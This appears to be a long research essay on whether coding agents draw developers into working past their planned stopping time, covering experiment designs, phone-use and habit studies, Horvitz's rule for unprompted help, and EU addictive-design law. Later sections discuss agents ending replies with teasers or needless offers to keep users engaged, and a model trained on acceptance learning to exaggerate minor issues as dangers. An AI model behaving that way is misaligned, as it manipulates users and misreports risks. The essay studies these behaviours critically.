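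The average chance of success is 0.5 in both groups, but the forecasts reduce the remaining variance from 0.25 to 0.09. Participants would see each forecast only after sending the request, so they couldn't use it to skip likely failures. After a fixed number of paid tasks, they could leave or continue without pay. If uncertainty keeps people prompting, the group with forecasts should leave sooner. Researchers should not run this test on a paying customer's agent, because the deliberate failures would make the customer lose real work.

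The same laboratory could delay finished results by ten minutes for one group and show them immediately to the other. A delay reduces the number of successes per hour, which gives even a sensible user less reason to continue, so researchers should compare overrun and regret rather than the number of turns. They would also have to stop participants from using a second agent while they wait.

The size of each turn may matter too. Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an app that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. In Bao's model, each minute has a true value *x*, and temptation adds *κ* per minute, but only for the next *χ* minutes. A person starts an activity of *n* minutes if

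*nx* + min(*n*, *χ*)*κ* > 0.

Suppose each further minute of prompting tonight is worth −0.3 to Ruth, but temptation adds 1 to each of the next five minutes. A five-minute turn then seems worth 5 × (−0.3) + 5 = 3.5, so she starts it and faces the same choice five minutes later. A 20-minute turn seems worth 20 × (−0.3) + 5 = −1, so she goes to bed. Researchers could test whether shorter turns keep people prompting longer by having the agent do the same job in one 20-minute turn or four five-minute turns. Turn length may matter less than video length does, because Ruth can walk away while the agent works.

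Bao's evidence for self-control problems comes from 11,512 viewers of one 80-episode drama. Some repeatedly bought the smallest pack of episodes, at about $0.62 an episode, although the largest pack cost $0.37 an episode. Buying a small pack can be sensible for someone who is unsure whether they will like the drama, so Bao calculated what would have happened if viewers had replaced one small pack with the next size up. The switch would have saved them money on average in only three of the drama's seven stages, so the support is weaker than the "strong evidence" Bao claims.

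### Asking for a stopping time

At the start of an evening session, researchers could ask developers when they want to stop and when they expect to. Suppose Ruth wants to stop at 21:00, expects to stop at 21:30 and stops at 23:40. She overran by 160 minutes but foresaw only 30 of them. Developers may be more willing to accept help if they foresee the problem, because otherwise they may see no need for it.

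The next morning, the researchers would ask whether she would make the same choice again and what had kept her working. They should ask before she reopens the project, because learning whether the code works could change her answer. If the site went down at 20:55, staying late might have been right. Participants should therefore be able to revise their stopping time and give a reason, and the researchers should keep both times.

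Asking people when they plan to stop may itself help them stop. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a randomly chosen half of participants and comparing when the two groups stop.

Regret is also an imperfect sign of compulsion, so it would help to ask people separately how much they enjoyed the session and how much they want another. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with each participant. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

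That share is hard to interpret alone, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a chatbot that sought a relationship instead of one that avoided it, about one more person developed the pattern. Compulsion may raise only the wish to continue, whereas pleasant absorption should also raise enjoyment.

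### Removing the value of a project

Habit researchers test whether a person still acts to get a reward after it has lost its value. They might let someone eat chocolate until full, then see whether that person still chooses it. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* explains that researchers run the final test without delivering any rewards, so people have to rely on what they expect the reward to be worth. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes other methods, including telling people that a currency has lost its value.

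*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a version that runs on people's own phones. Participants could open an app at any time and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds, and they found gold on about one visit in three. The warehouse that stored the gold filled up on the third day for one group and on the tenth for the others. After that, visits earned nothing and cost a small amount. Participants who kept visiting did so out of habit or for some other reason.

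Researchers could pay developers to build a small program with a coding agent over several weeks, with a bonus for each working feature. One evening, a random half would learn that the client had cancelled the project. They would still receive the full payment, but nobody would use the code, and each further prompt would cost them 20 cents. The others would continue as before. If the cancelled group kept prompting at nearly the same rate, the program's value could not explain why they continued.

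Some participants might still want to finish the program, to learn from it or show it to a friend. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns against mistaking this kind of motive for habit. In one study it re-examines, the people who seemed to act from habit also rated the supposedly devalued reward as more appealing than others did. Researchers should therefore ask each participant what finishing the program is worth to them.

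A developer who stops work as soon as a project is cancelled might still be compulsive. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviewed 11 such tests in people who used drugs, and eight counted against the theory that addiction is a habit. It argues that people may choose a drug deliberately because they value it too highly, especially in a low mood. A developer with a similar problem might drop the cancelled project and start another at 1am, so researchers would need to record the developer's prompting on every project.

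Habits are also hard to create in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. It would be better to recruit developers who have already used coding agents heavily for months.

### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

Offering people a limit on their use tests whether they want help stopping and whether the limit changes what they do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used this approach to study phone use. It defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

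The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these combined. Each person had a 25% chance of receiving a bonus and, independently, a 60% chance of receiving a tool for setting limits.

The bonus paid people $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people without a bonus in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit formation.

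The limit tool let people set a daily maximum for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the tool blocked the app. Some people could get more time immediately or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could not extend it at all. Nobody had to set a limit, but 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time went to other apps.

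People also gave up money for the tool. The researchers asked them to choose repeatedly between keeping it for three weeks and receiving various amounts of cash. A small random group got what they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Participants valued the tool at $4.20 on average. This suggests that many people expected to break their own plans, since someone who always keeps their plans has little reason to pay for a tool that enforces them.

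To estimate how much use was due to self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues combined the two results. The limit reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks, and they assumed that it removed all temptation. The bonus results implied that, in the long run, each extra minute of daily use creates about 0.49 minutes more through habit. If *D* is the long-run effect of temptation, then

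*D* = 24.3 + 0.49*D*,

which gives a *D* of about 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153.

Random assignment makes the 22-minute reduction strong evidence that the tool changed behaviour. The 31% estimate is less certain because it depends on the model. The effect of the limit shrank slightly over time, but it should have grown if old habits fade. The 31% estimate may also be too low, because many people extended their limits and probably still felt some temptation.

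The effect also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had less effect. In an experiment on an online game, Acland and Chow found that only about 25% of players used voluntary limits. Offering the limits shortened sessions by 2.8% and made them 6.1% less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5% more weeks.

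### Adapting the limit for work

People may want to work more than they do, so total time with an agent is the wrong thing to limit. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan ran a year-long experiment in which data entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay for low output and offered nothing extra for high output. The workers chose it 36% of the time, apparently to make themselves work harder, and it raised output by the same amount as an 18% higher rate of pay would. An agent might similarly help a developer start a job they have been putting off. A limit for Ruth should therefore apply only after her chosen stopping time.

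The bonus would need a similar change. Paying developers for fewer hours with an agent could make them do the same work by hand. Researchers could instead pay them for each evening they stop on time, then end the payments and see whether the improvement lasts. The payment would have to be large enough for developers' incomes, since $2.50 an hour may not affect someone who earns far more.

Researchers would also have to measure the person's time across every device and tool. Otherwise, they would miss the time a developer spends in Codex after reaching the limit in Claude Code. Time an agent spends working alone should not count, because its user may be asleep.

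A strict lock could do serious harm during an emergency, so developers on call would need a way around it. The employer should not know who has chosen a limit, and should agree not to penalise anyone for stopping. Otherwise, a developer might refuse the limit out of fear for their job.

People may pay for a limit they don't need. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, gave people a tedious task with tempting YouTube videos beside it and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. A significant share overestimated how much they needed this. Researchers can check for the same mistake by giving the limit to only some of the developers who ask for it and measuring how often the others work past it.

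### Measuring value instead of activity

Prompts, commits and lines of code measure activity, which can increase without making anyone better off. One way to measure value is to count the code people still use after 30 days. To count, code has to run or serve a reader during that period, not just remain in the project. Suppose sessions with closing offers produce 300 lines of code and sessions without them produce 240, but in both groups 150 lines are still in use after 30 days. The offers would have increased activity by 25% without increasing the amount of code that stays in use.

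The number of lines of code in use is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since one line that fixes a payment fault may be worth more than a thousand others. Researchers could also ask developers how long they would spend rebuilding a feature if it disappeared. For code meant only for learning or fun, they would have to ask whether it served that purpose.

Defects matter because an agent can produce code quickly but leave problems behind. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up development only in settings that were new to AI, while code complexity and warnings rose in all settings. Reviewers who do not know which version of the agent a developer used should count the defects and rate their severity.

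Researchers should measure sleep with a wearable device, because the time of someone's last prompt does not show when they fell asleep. They should also measure the following night, in case people make up the lost sleep.

### How many sessions a study needs

A common rule gives the number of observations needed in each group as

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

Suppose session length has a standard deviation of 90 minutes and removing the agent's unprompted offers shortens sessions by 6 minutes on average. To have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need 16 × (90/6)², or 3,600, sessions per group. If the effect were 17 minutes, about 450 would be enough.

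The rule treats sessions as independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes *m* sessions with a correlation of *r* between them, a study that assigns whole people to groups needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many sessions. With 20 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 6.7, so each group needs 24,120 sessions, or 1,206 people, instead of the 180 people needed under the rule.

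Researchers could reduce this number by having each person use both versions of the agent. Each person is then compared with themselves, so the study needs 3,600 × (1 − 0.3), or 2,520, sessions per version. If each person contributes ten sessions with each version, 252 people are enough.

This design works poorly if one version's effects carry over into the next session, as a new habit would. Using each version for a longer block of time reduces the problem. *Self-Control at Work* rotated each worker through different contracts in random order, changing them every eight or twelve days, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*.

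An average reduction of 6 minutes could also mean that one session in twenty becomes two hours shorter and the rest don't change. Researchers should decide in advance to report both the average and the share of sessions with very long overruns.

### Testing the effect of a retention signal

Experiments on users cannot show whether training made an agent produce useless offers. To test this, a company could train two copies of one saved model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One copy's reward would include a retention signal, such as whether the user returned the next day. The other copy would receive the same retention scores shuffled at random among its replies. Both rewards would be equally noisy, but only the unshuffled scores could train the model to produce replies that bring users back.

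The company would give both copies the same 1,000 finished tasks and collect their offers. Developers would judge whether the work offered was worth the time, without knowing which copy had offered it. Suppose the copy with the real retention signal made 120 useless offers and the other made 50. If the gap persisted after the company repeated the training several times, the signal would be the likely cause. The judges should also count useful warnings, because a model that points out more real faults may also make more bad suggestions.

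Companies can run such comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be more engaging. In one test, Meta trained two models from the same saved version on different sets of conversations. The one trained on recent conversations raised engagement among active users by 10.6% compared with the other. Meta typically gave each version to 10% of users for a week.

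Meta also predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes and used the prediction to select training examples. It already monitored features such as emoji and reply length, so it could probably count useless offers too. One version that scored unusually well on predicted preferences reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%. A model trained for retention may similarly fail to bring more people back, so if it makes no extra offers, researchers should check that retention rose before concluding that the signal is harmless.

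*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) combines a reward based on users' "love" reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. A company could adapt this setup by replacing the "love" reward with a retention reward, then test whether strong rewards for helpfulness and safety prevent useless offers.

### Who holds the data

A complete study would need agent companies, employers and developers to cooperate, because each has different information. The companies that make agents have the prompts, the offers, the model versions and the training rewards. Employers often have the code history, defect reports and performance targets. The developers who use the agents know when they meant to stop and whether they regret the time they spent.

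Independent researchers can still run most of the tests on people. They could recruit volunteers and modify an open-source agent to hide its closing offers in randomly chosen sessions. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, have shown that researchers can run controlled studies of developers using commercial-style agents.

Volunteers could also donate their usage records. The hobby project *Claude Dependency*, by Roux, shows one anonymous developer's month with Claude, with 1,443 prompts and 149 active hours. About 16% of the prompts came between midnight and 5am. The site labels this person's dependency "chronic", but the label has no clinical basis, and the person may have planned to work at night. Such records would be much more informative if volunteers also set a stopping time in advance.

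Researchers can use public code to study changes in working habits without any company's help. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects with 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Code reviews became faster and less detailed in both groups. Without the second group, a wider trend could have looked like an effect of agents. But public code cannot show which offers a developer saw.

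Outsiders could also run the training comparison on an open model with simulated users, as Williams and Carroll did. In their longer conversations, a second model estimated how likely the user was to leave early. Researchers could give each simulated developer a planned stopping time and set the benefit of each offer, so that the researchers would know which offers were useless. Another method that doesn't require a company's data is to adjust an open model's internal activity. Kirk and colleagues did this to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour, and a similar adjustment might control how often an agent makes offers. These methods could show that a retention signal can produce useless offers, but only a company's own training records can show whether it did so in a commercial agent.

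## Designing offers and sessions that let people stop

Companies can make coding agents easier to leave without first finding out how many people use them compulsively. When an agent finishes a task, it can offer more work, report what it found, or end the reply. Researchers have studied similar choices since the 1990s, mainly to avoid interrupting people who are busy. An offer to someone who is about to stop barely interrupts anything, but they can lose an hour of sleep by accepting it.

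### Horvitz's rule for offering help

Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should act unasked only when the expected benefits to the user outweigh the expected drawbacks. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can start a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each e-mail its user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to arrange a meeting. Based on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help with scheduling, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

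Horvitz's calculation assigns a value to each of four outcomes, because the user may or may not want help and the software may or may not provide it. In a simplified version, doing nothing counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that the user wants the help, *B* the minutes that wanted help saves and *C* the minutes that unwanted help costs, the software should offer help only if

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0.

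Suppose an offer has a 0.3 chance of saving Ruth 10 minutes and otherwise wastes one minute of her attention. On average it saves her 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 minutes. With these numbers, an offer is worth making whenever its chance of being useful is above 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that followed this rule could reasonably end most of its replies with an offer.

The rule also covers the choice between asking and acting. Suppose that doing the work without asking saves Ruth 11 minutes if she wants it, since she has no question to answer, and that undoing it takes her 8 minutes if she doesn't. The agent should then stay silent when *p* is below 0.09, ask when it is between 0.09 and 0.875, and go ahead only above 0.875. Late in the evening, asking may be less cautious than it looks, because the question alone can keep Ruth at her desk.

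LookOut's questions also expired. If the user was too busy to respond, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A coding agent's closing offer usually stays at the bottom of the conversation until the user comes back.

### Adding the cost of a longer session

To include unwanted session length, let *r* be the amount by which an offer raises the chance of an overrun, *L* the length of that overrun in minutes, and *w* the cost of each of those minutes compared with an ordinary one. The agent should make the offer only if

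*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *wrL* > 0.

If the offer to Ruth raises the chance of a 40-minute overrun by 0.1, and each of those minutes counts fully, the last term is 4 minutes and the offer's value falls from +2.3 to −1.7. For the offer to be worth making, the chance that she wants the help would have to exceed 5/11, or about 45%, instead of 9%.

The result depends heavily on *w*. If half of the overrun is useful work, so that *w* is 0.5, the offer is still worth 0.3 minutes. If Ruth counts each minute past her bedtime as three, so that *w* is 3, the offer is worth −9.7 minutes. At three in the afternoon, with no stopping time near, the last term is zero and the original rule applies.

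An agent can also save an offer for later. Suppose the chance that Ruth wants the work is slightly lower in the morning, at 0.25.

| Option in the evening | Expected saving | Expected interruption | Expected overrun | Total in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the work now | 3 | −0.7 | −4 | −1.7 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the offer for the morning | 2.5 | −0.75 | 0 | +1.75 |

A company could estimate *r* by hiding offers in randomly chosen sessions and comparing the overruns.

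*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) adapts Horvitz's rule to coding agents but leaves this cost out. It proposes that an agent should choose between notifying the developer, asking a question, drafting some work and staying silent. It defines the cost of interruption as the disruption to the developer's concentration, and suggests estimating it from signs such as idle time and the pace of editing. Someone who has just finished a task is idle and has little concentration to break, so the formula would favour an offer just when they might otherwise stop working.

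Their proposal treats silence as a deliberate choice and recommends it whenever a fact can safely wait. Bui and Evangelopoulos checked the public documentation of five coding products, including GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Claude Code Routines, and found no meaningful calculation of how disruptive an interruption would be and no explicit option to stay silent. Companies may do these things without publishing them.

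### What studies of proactive assistants measured

Much of the early research concerned code completion, where the software suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion saves time. Leaving aside the delay before a suggestion appears, the chance of acceptance has to be higher than

time to check the suggestion ÷ (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion).

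If checking takes 10 seconds, writing takes 60 and editing takes 20, the threshold is 10/(60 − 20), or 25%, which happens to match the threshold in Cursor's simplified reward. The calculation ends when the programmer finishes that piece of code, so it does not count an extra hour spent on something else.

The team could not estimate all these times reliably, so they trained a filter to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They tested it on records of 168,000 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers. The filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. Because the test used old records, it cannot show how programmers would have behaved with the filter on.

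In separate data from 21 programmers, a model correctly predicted whether they would accept a suggestion 62% of the time from the code and the suggestion, and 84% when it was also told what the programmer was doing, such as thinking or checking documentation. Mozannar and colleagues also found that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance could favour fragments over complete pieces of code. An agent that chose its closing offers this way might similarly tend to offer small, easy extras.

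A later study, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025), tested a filter in daily use. The filter predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion from signals such as typing speed and undo commands, and requested none when the chance was low. Over four months, with nine active developers, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and requests to the model fell by about 35%.

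The filter probably explains only part of the improvement. Before the change, developers would have accepted 184 out of 1,000 suggestions. Even if the filter removed 350 of them and never removed one that developers would have accepted, acceptance would rise only to 184/650, or 28.3%. The researchers compared two periods, so the rest of the rise may reflect different tasks or a different mix of users.

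*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested programming assistants that make suggestions without being asked. Sixty-five students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. They passed 12 to 18% more test cases with the proactive versions. Two of these versions waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 80% and 90% of the students who used them preferred them to the ordinary assistant. The third waited only five seconds and showed more suggestions at a time. Students still passed about 12% more test cases with it, but only 47% preferred it.

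*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on closing offers. Eighteen students each completed three programming tasks, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with proactive versions. The proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. The assistants intervened most often when a student had completed a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed more help. Students ignored about half of all interventions made at that point.

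Students interpreted each response from the proactive versions in about 19 seconds, compared with 35 otherwise. But they did not complete the tasks significantly faster, and they rated the proactive versions as more disruptive.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) observed professional developers doing their normal work with an assistant that suggested code quality improvements inside a JetBrains code editor. Over five days of use, the assistant intervened 229 times on 18 machines, and 15 developers completed the final survey.

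| When the assistant intervened | Interventions | Developers engaged | Developers dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not given here |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers counted as engaging with a suggestion if they opened it, whether or not they used it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the best time to intervene is at the end of a unit of work, such as after a commit, because the developer has attention to spare. That is also a natural time to stop working, so the 52% engagement rate could mean that developers welcomed a useful review or that many of them took on another task just as they were about to finish.

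Developers responded to suggestions in about 45 seconds when the assistant started the conversation and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. The assistant's unprompted suggestions were more often ready-made changes, which may explain much of the gap. In the survey, 66% said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered them reliable.

None of these five studies reports whether people worked longer than they had planned. Chen and colleagues fixed the length of each session, and Pu and colleagues allowed at most 30 minutes per task, so neither could have observed people working late. The two field studies followed people through ordinary work and could have recorded when they planned to stop, but they report only acceptance, engagement and perceived speed. The evidence supports well-timed help during a task, but it doesn't show whether that help makes the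 working day longer.

### Five ways to end the same task

Suppose that at 20:46 Ruth's agent has fixed the cancellation e-mails and found the same fault in the reminder e-mails, which next go out at ten the following morning. It could end its reply in any of these ways.

| Form | Closing message |
|---|---|
| Teaser | "The cancellation e-mails are fixed. I also spotted something your members will notice tomorrow. Want to know what?" |
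| Open question | "The cancellation e-mails are fixed. What should we improve next?" |
| Complete list of remaining defects | "The cancellation e-mails are fixed. One known fault remains: the reminder e-mails also show the wrong hour. I have not checked the calendar page." |
| Note saved for tomorrow | "The cancellation e-mails are fixed. The reminders have the same fault, and the next ones go out at 10:00. I have saved a note with the cause and a ten-minute repair." |
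| Plain statement | "The cancellation e-mails are fixed, and their tests pass." |

The teaser is the worst of the five because Ruth has to take another turn to learn whether she can stop. Huang and colleagues instruct the models that judge engagement hooks to treat withholding information that the assistant could give at once as one sign of a hook. Designers can apply the same test by replacing every hint with the fact behind it, and cutting the sentence if there is no such fact.

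The open question is less manipulative but also less useful. It leaves out the fault in the reminders and invites Ruth to think of new work.

A list of defects helps a developer decide whether to stop. An agent can list only the defects it knows about, so it should also mention what it did not check. A conscientious developer who sees fourteen small defects at nine in the evening may start fixing them. Sorting the list by what would happen if each defect waited until morning would reduce that risk.

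For Ruth, the saved note is probably best. She learns that the fault has a deadline and the repair is short, so she can do it now or before ten the next day. The note would work badly for her if she could not work the next morning. It also gives her a reason to come back, which could count as a hook under a strict reading of the definition Huang and colleagues use. But a note that contains all the facts and stays in the project until she opens it is much less of a lure than a text message at breakfast.

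The plain statement makes it easiest to stop, but here it would hide a known fault. It can also be premature. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that users corrected or otherwise pushed back against the agent after about 46% of prompts. An agent should therefore state what it checked, as the message about the tests does, rather than declare the whole job finished. Some users also want to be told when nothing is wrong. In that situation, a student in the experiment by Chen and colleagues wanted the assistant to "tell me that everything is good."

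The wording of an offer may matter too. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a proactive writing assistant for a week and found it less intrusive when it used small visual cues and wording that did not tell them what to do. A coding agent could leave the decision open by saying "The reminders show the wrong hour" rather than "Shall I fix the reminders now?", which asks for an answer right away. The study did not test coding agents or whether people stopped sooner.

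### Why a quiet agent must still report faults

One objection to quieter agents is that they can leave a serious fault unreported. People do not reliably ask for help when they need it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) notes that often fewer than 10% of online survey respondents use optional explanations. In the paper's own experiment with 32 people, help that arrived when sensors suggested difficulty raised correct answers from 41% to 62%. Survey questions are unlike code, but a developer is even less likely to ask about a fault that only the agent has seen.

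The extended rule already gives serious faults a high priority. If a warning has a 0.5 chance of saving Ruth 120 minutes, it is worth 60 − 0.5 − 4, or 55.5 minutes, after subtracting the expected overrun. Even a 1% chance of a fault that would take ten hours to fix can be enough to justify a warning, because the expected loss is six minutes, more than the four minutes of expected overrun.

Designers can apply different rules to warnings and optional extras. The agent would always report a fault that could lose data, expose private information, mislead customers or break something before the user's next session. It would state the consequence and the deadline, but need not add an offer. Extras such as tidier code or a new feature would go into a file that the user can open at any time. The agent would mention them only on request or when the user has plenty of time left.

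Students' choices in the experiment by Chen and colleagues fit this division. They explicitly accepted 69 suggestions, 18 of which concerned hidden errors, and explicitly rejected six, five of which concerned efficiency or code organisation. These numbers are small, and the tasks rewarded correct code more than tidy code. Students accepted ideas for new features as often as reports of hidden errors, so users do want some extras.

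An agent will sometimes put an item in the wrong group, for example by treating an outdated security library as a tidiness issue. Showing users the list of withheld items gives them some protection against this, and an automatic rule could move anything involving security, payments or personal data to the warnings.

If warnings are always shown, a reward based on acceptance could teach a model to describe optional extras as dangers, so that "three files handle times differently" becomes "your time handling is at risk". Companies could check for this by having developers review a sample of warnings and recording what share describe a real fault. If that share falls as acceptance rises, the model may be learning to exaggerate.

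A rule against closing offers should still allow questions about ambiguous requests. *SWE-chat* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A question before the work starts can prevent an hour of repairs, so discouraging all questions could make sessions longer.

### End times, pauses and batched reports

A quieter agent does not help much if the user keeps thinking of new tasks, as Ruth did with her waiting list. For that, the session itself needs a stopping point. Before starting, a user could set an end time, and the agent could plan around it in four steps:

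1. It estimates how long each new request will take and says so if the work is unlikely to fit.
2. It saves a working version before any risky change.
3. Near the end time, it finishes or sets aside the current task and writes a short note on where to resume.
4. At the end time, it pauses before it accepts a new request.

The second step might have saved Ruth the most time. If the agent had kept the version from 21:15, she could have restored it in a minute instead of repairing the calendar page, and gone to bed with a working site.

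The phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives the best evidence for limits that people set in advance. If its 16% reduction applied to Ruth's 160-minute overrun, she would stop about 26 minutes earlier, at 23:14. That would be a real improvement, but she would still overrun by more than two hours. The effect could be larger or smaller at work, where people have better reasons to override a limit.

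A limit that users have to find in a settings menu will probably help less. Most players ignored the voluntary limits in Acland and Chow's experiment on an online game. An agent could instead ask users once, at the start of an evening session, what limit they want, and accept "no limit" as an answer.

Studies of gambling and television provide some support for pauses. Slower play reduced spending in the online roulette experiment, and people watched less Netflix with autoplay off. Bao's model of temptation suggests how long a pause should be. In the earlier example, prompting was worth −0.3 per minute to Ruth without temptation, and temptation affected only the next five minutes. If the agent waited ten minutes before starting, a five-minute turn would fall outside that period and be worth 5 × (−0.3), or −1.5, so she would go to bed. A person who spent the ten minutes planning the next prompt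 might get no benefit.

A reminder is milder than a pause. Suppose a message at nine o'clock has a 0.1 chance of preventing a 40-minute overrun and otherwise wastes a minute. By Horvitz's rule, it is worth 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.1 minutes. The 0.1 is an assumption, because the trials on phones, games, roulette and Netflix did not isolate the effect of a reminder. The message stays worthwhile until its chance of preventing the overrun falls below 1/41, about 2.4%, which could happen if users learn to dismiss it without reading. One reminder at the end of a turn is therefore a better start than one every ten minutes.

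People who run several agents need a different solution, because one agent is nearly always still working. The software could hold back finished reports and deliver them together. In the earlier example, four agents each work for 15 minutes per turn, and the developer spends five minutes handling each report. If reports arrive one by one, the developer handles 12 an hour and has no free time. If the software delivers all four every 40 minutes, the developer handles six an hour and has 20 free minutes in every 40. All four agents have finished just before each delivery, so the developer can leave then without abandoning a running job.

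This halves the output, which few people would accept all day. Doing it only in the last hour before a chosen end time loses much less output. Warnings about urgent faults should still arrive immediately.

### The objection of paternalism

Some developers will object that adults can decide for themselves when to stop. A late night may be worth it, and nagging people about bedtime treats them like children. An agent also cannot tell from a log whether someone is working compulsively, enjoying the work or on call for an emergency.

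The objection is strong against limits that a company or employer imposes, but much weaker against removing closing offers, because users can still ask for anything. Ending every reply with an offer also influences people, and few users chose this.

Limits that people choose for themselves are harder to call paternalistic. Most participants in the phone experiment set a limit and still had one in the final weeks. But Ek and Samahita found that people can overestimate how much they need limits, so a limit should be easy to remove for future sessions. Removing it for the current session could require a short wait or a typed reason, except in an emergency.

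Horvitz's LookOut gave users similar control. They could set the thresholds at which the program asked a question or acted, or switch to a manual mode in which it acted only when they clicked. Participants in the writing study by Zhang and colleagues also decided in advance when their assistant could step in. A coding agent could have three settings for unprompted offers: always, only before the end time, and never. Warnings would stay on in all three.

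The default still matters because many people never change their settings. The safest default is probably for the agent to report faults, leave out optional extras at the end of a task, and set no time limit. An enthusiastic user would have to make one extra request to get those extras, which is less harmful than offering them unprompted to a vulnerable user who could lose a night's sleep as a result.

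### Law on addictive design

European lawmakers have begun to regulate addictive design, but their proposals so far focus on consumers. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. That proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

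The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's chapter on digital fairness contains nearly twenty new obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that one of them would let users turn off addictive features. The proposal is not law, as the European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it when the Commission published it.

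In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Counting lost time as harm is much the same adjustment as the extra term in Horvitz's rule.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users. The low use of voluntary limits in Acland and Chow's experiment supports this concern. An off switch helps only people who find and use it, and those who have trouble stopping may be reluctant to do either.

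The proposal's full title limits it to practices between businesses and consumers. EU consumer law generally protects people acting outside their trade or profession. A developer who pays for an agent to build a game at home would probably count as a consumer, but one who uses an employer's account probably would not. Ruth was working on the gym's site, so she might have no protection even though she was at home in the evening.

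It is also uncertain whether a closing offer would count as an addictive feature. The proposal addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer protection in relation to AI agents among the matters that still need careful study. Consumer rules could nevertheless affect workplaces indirectly, because a company that has to build an off switch for home subscribers may find it easier to give the same switch to everyone.
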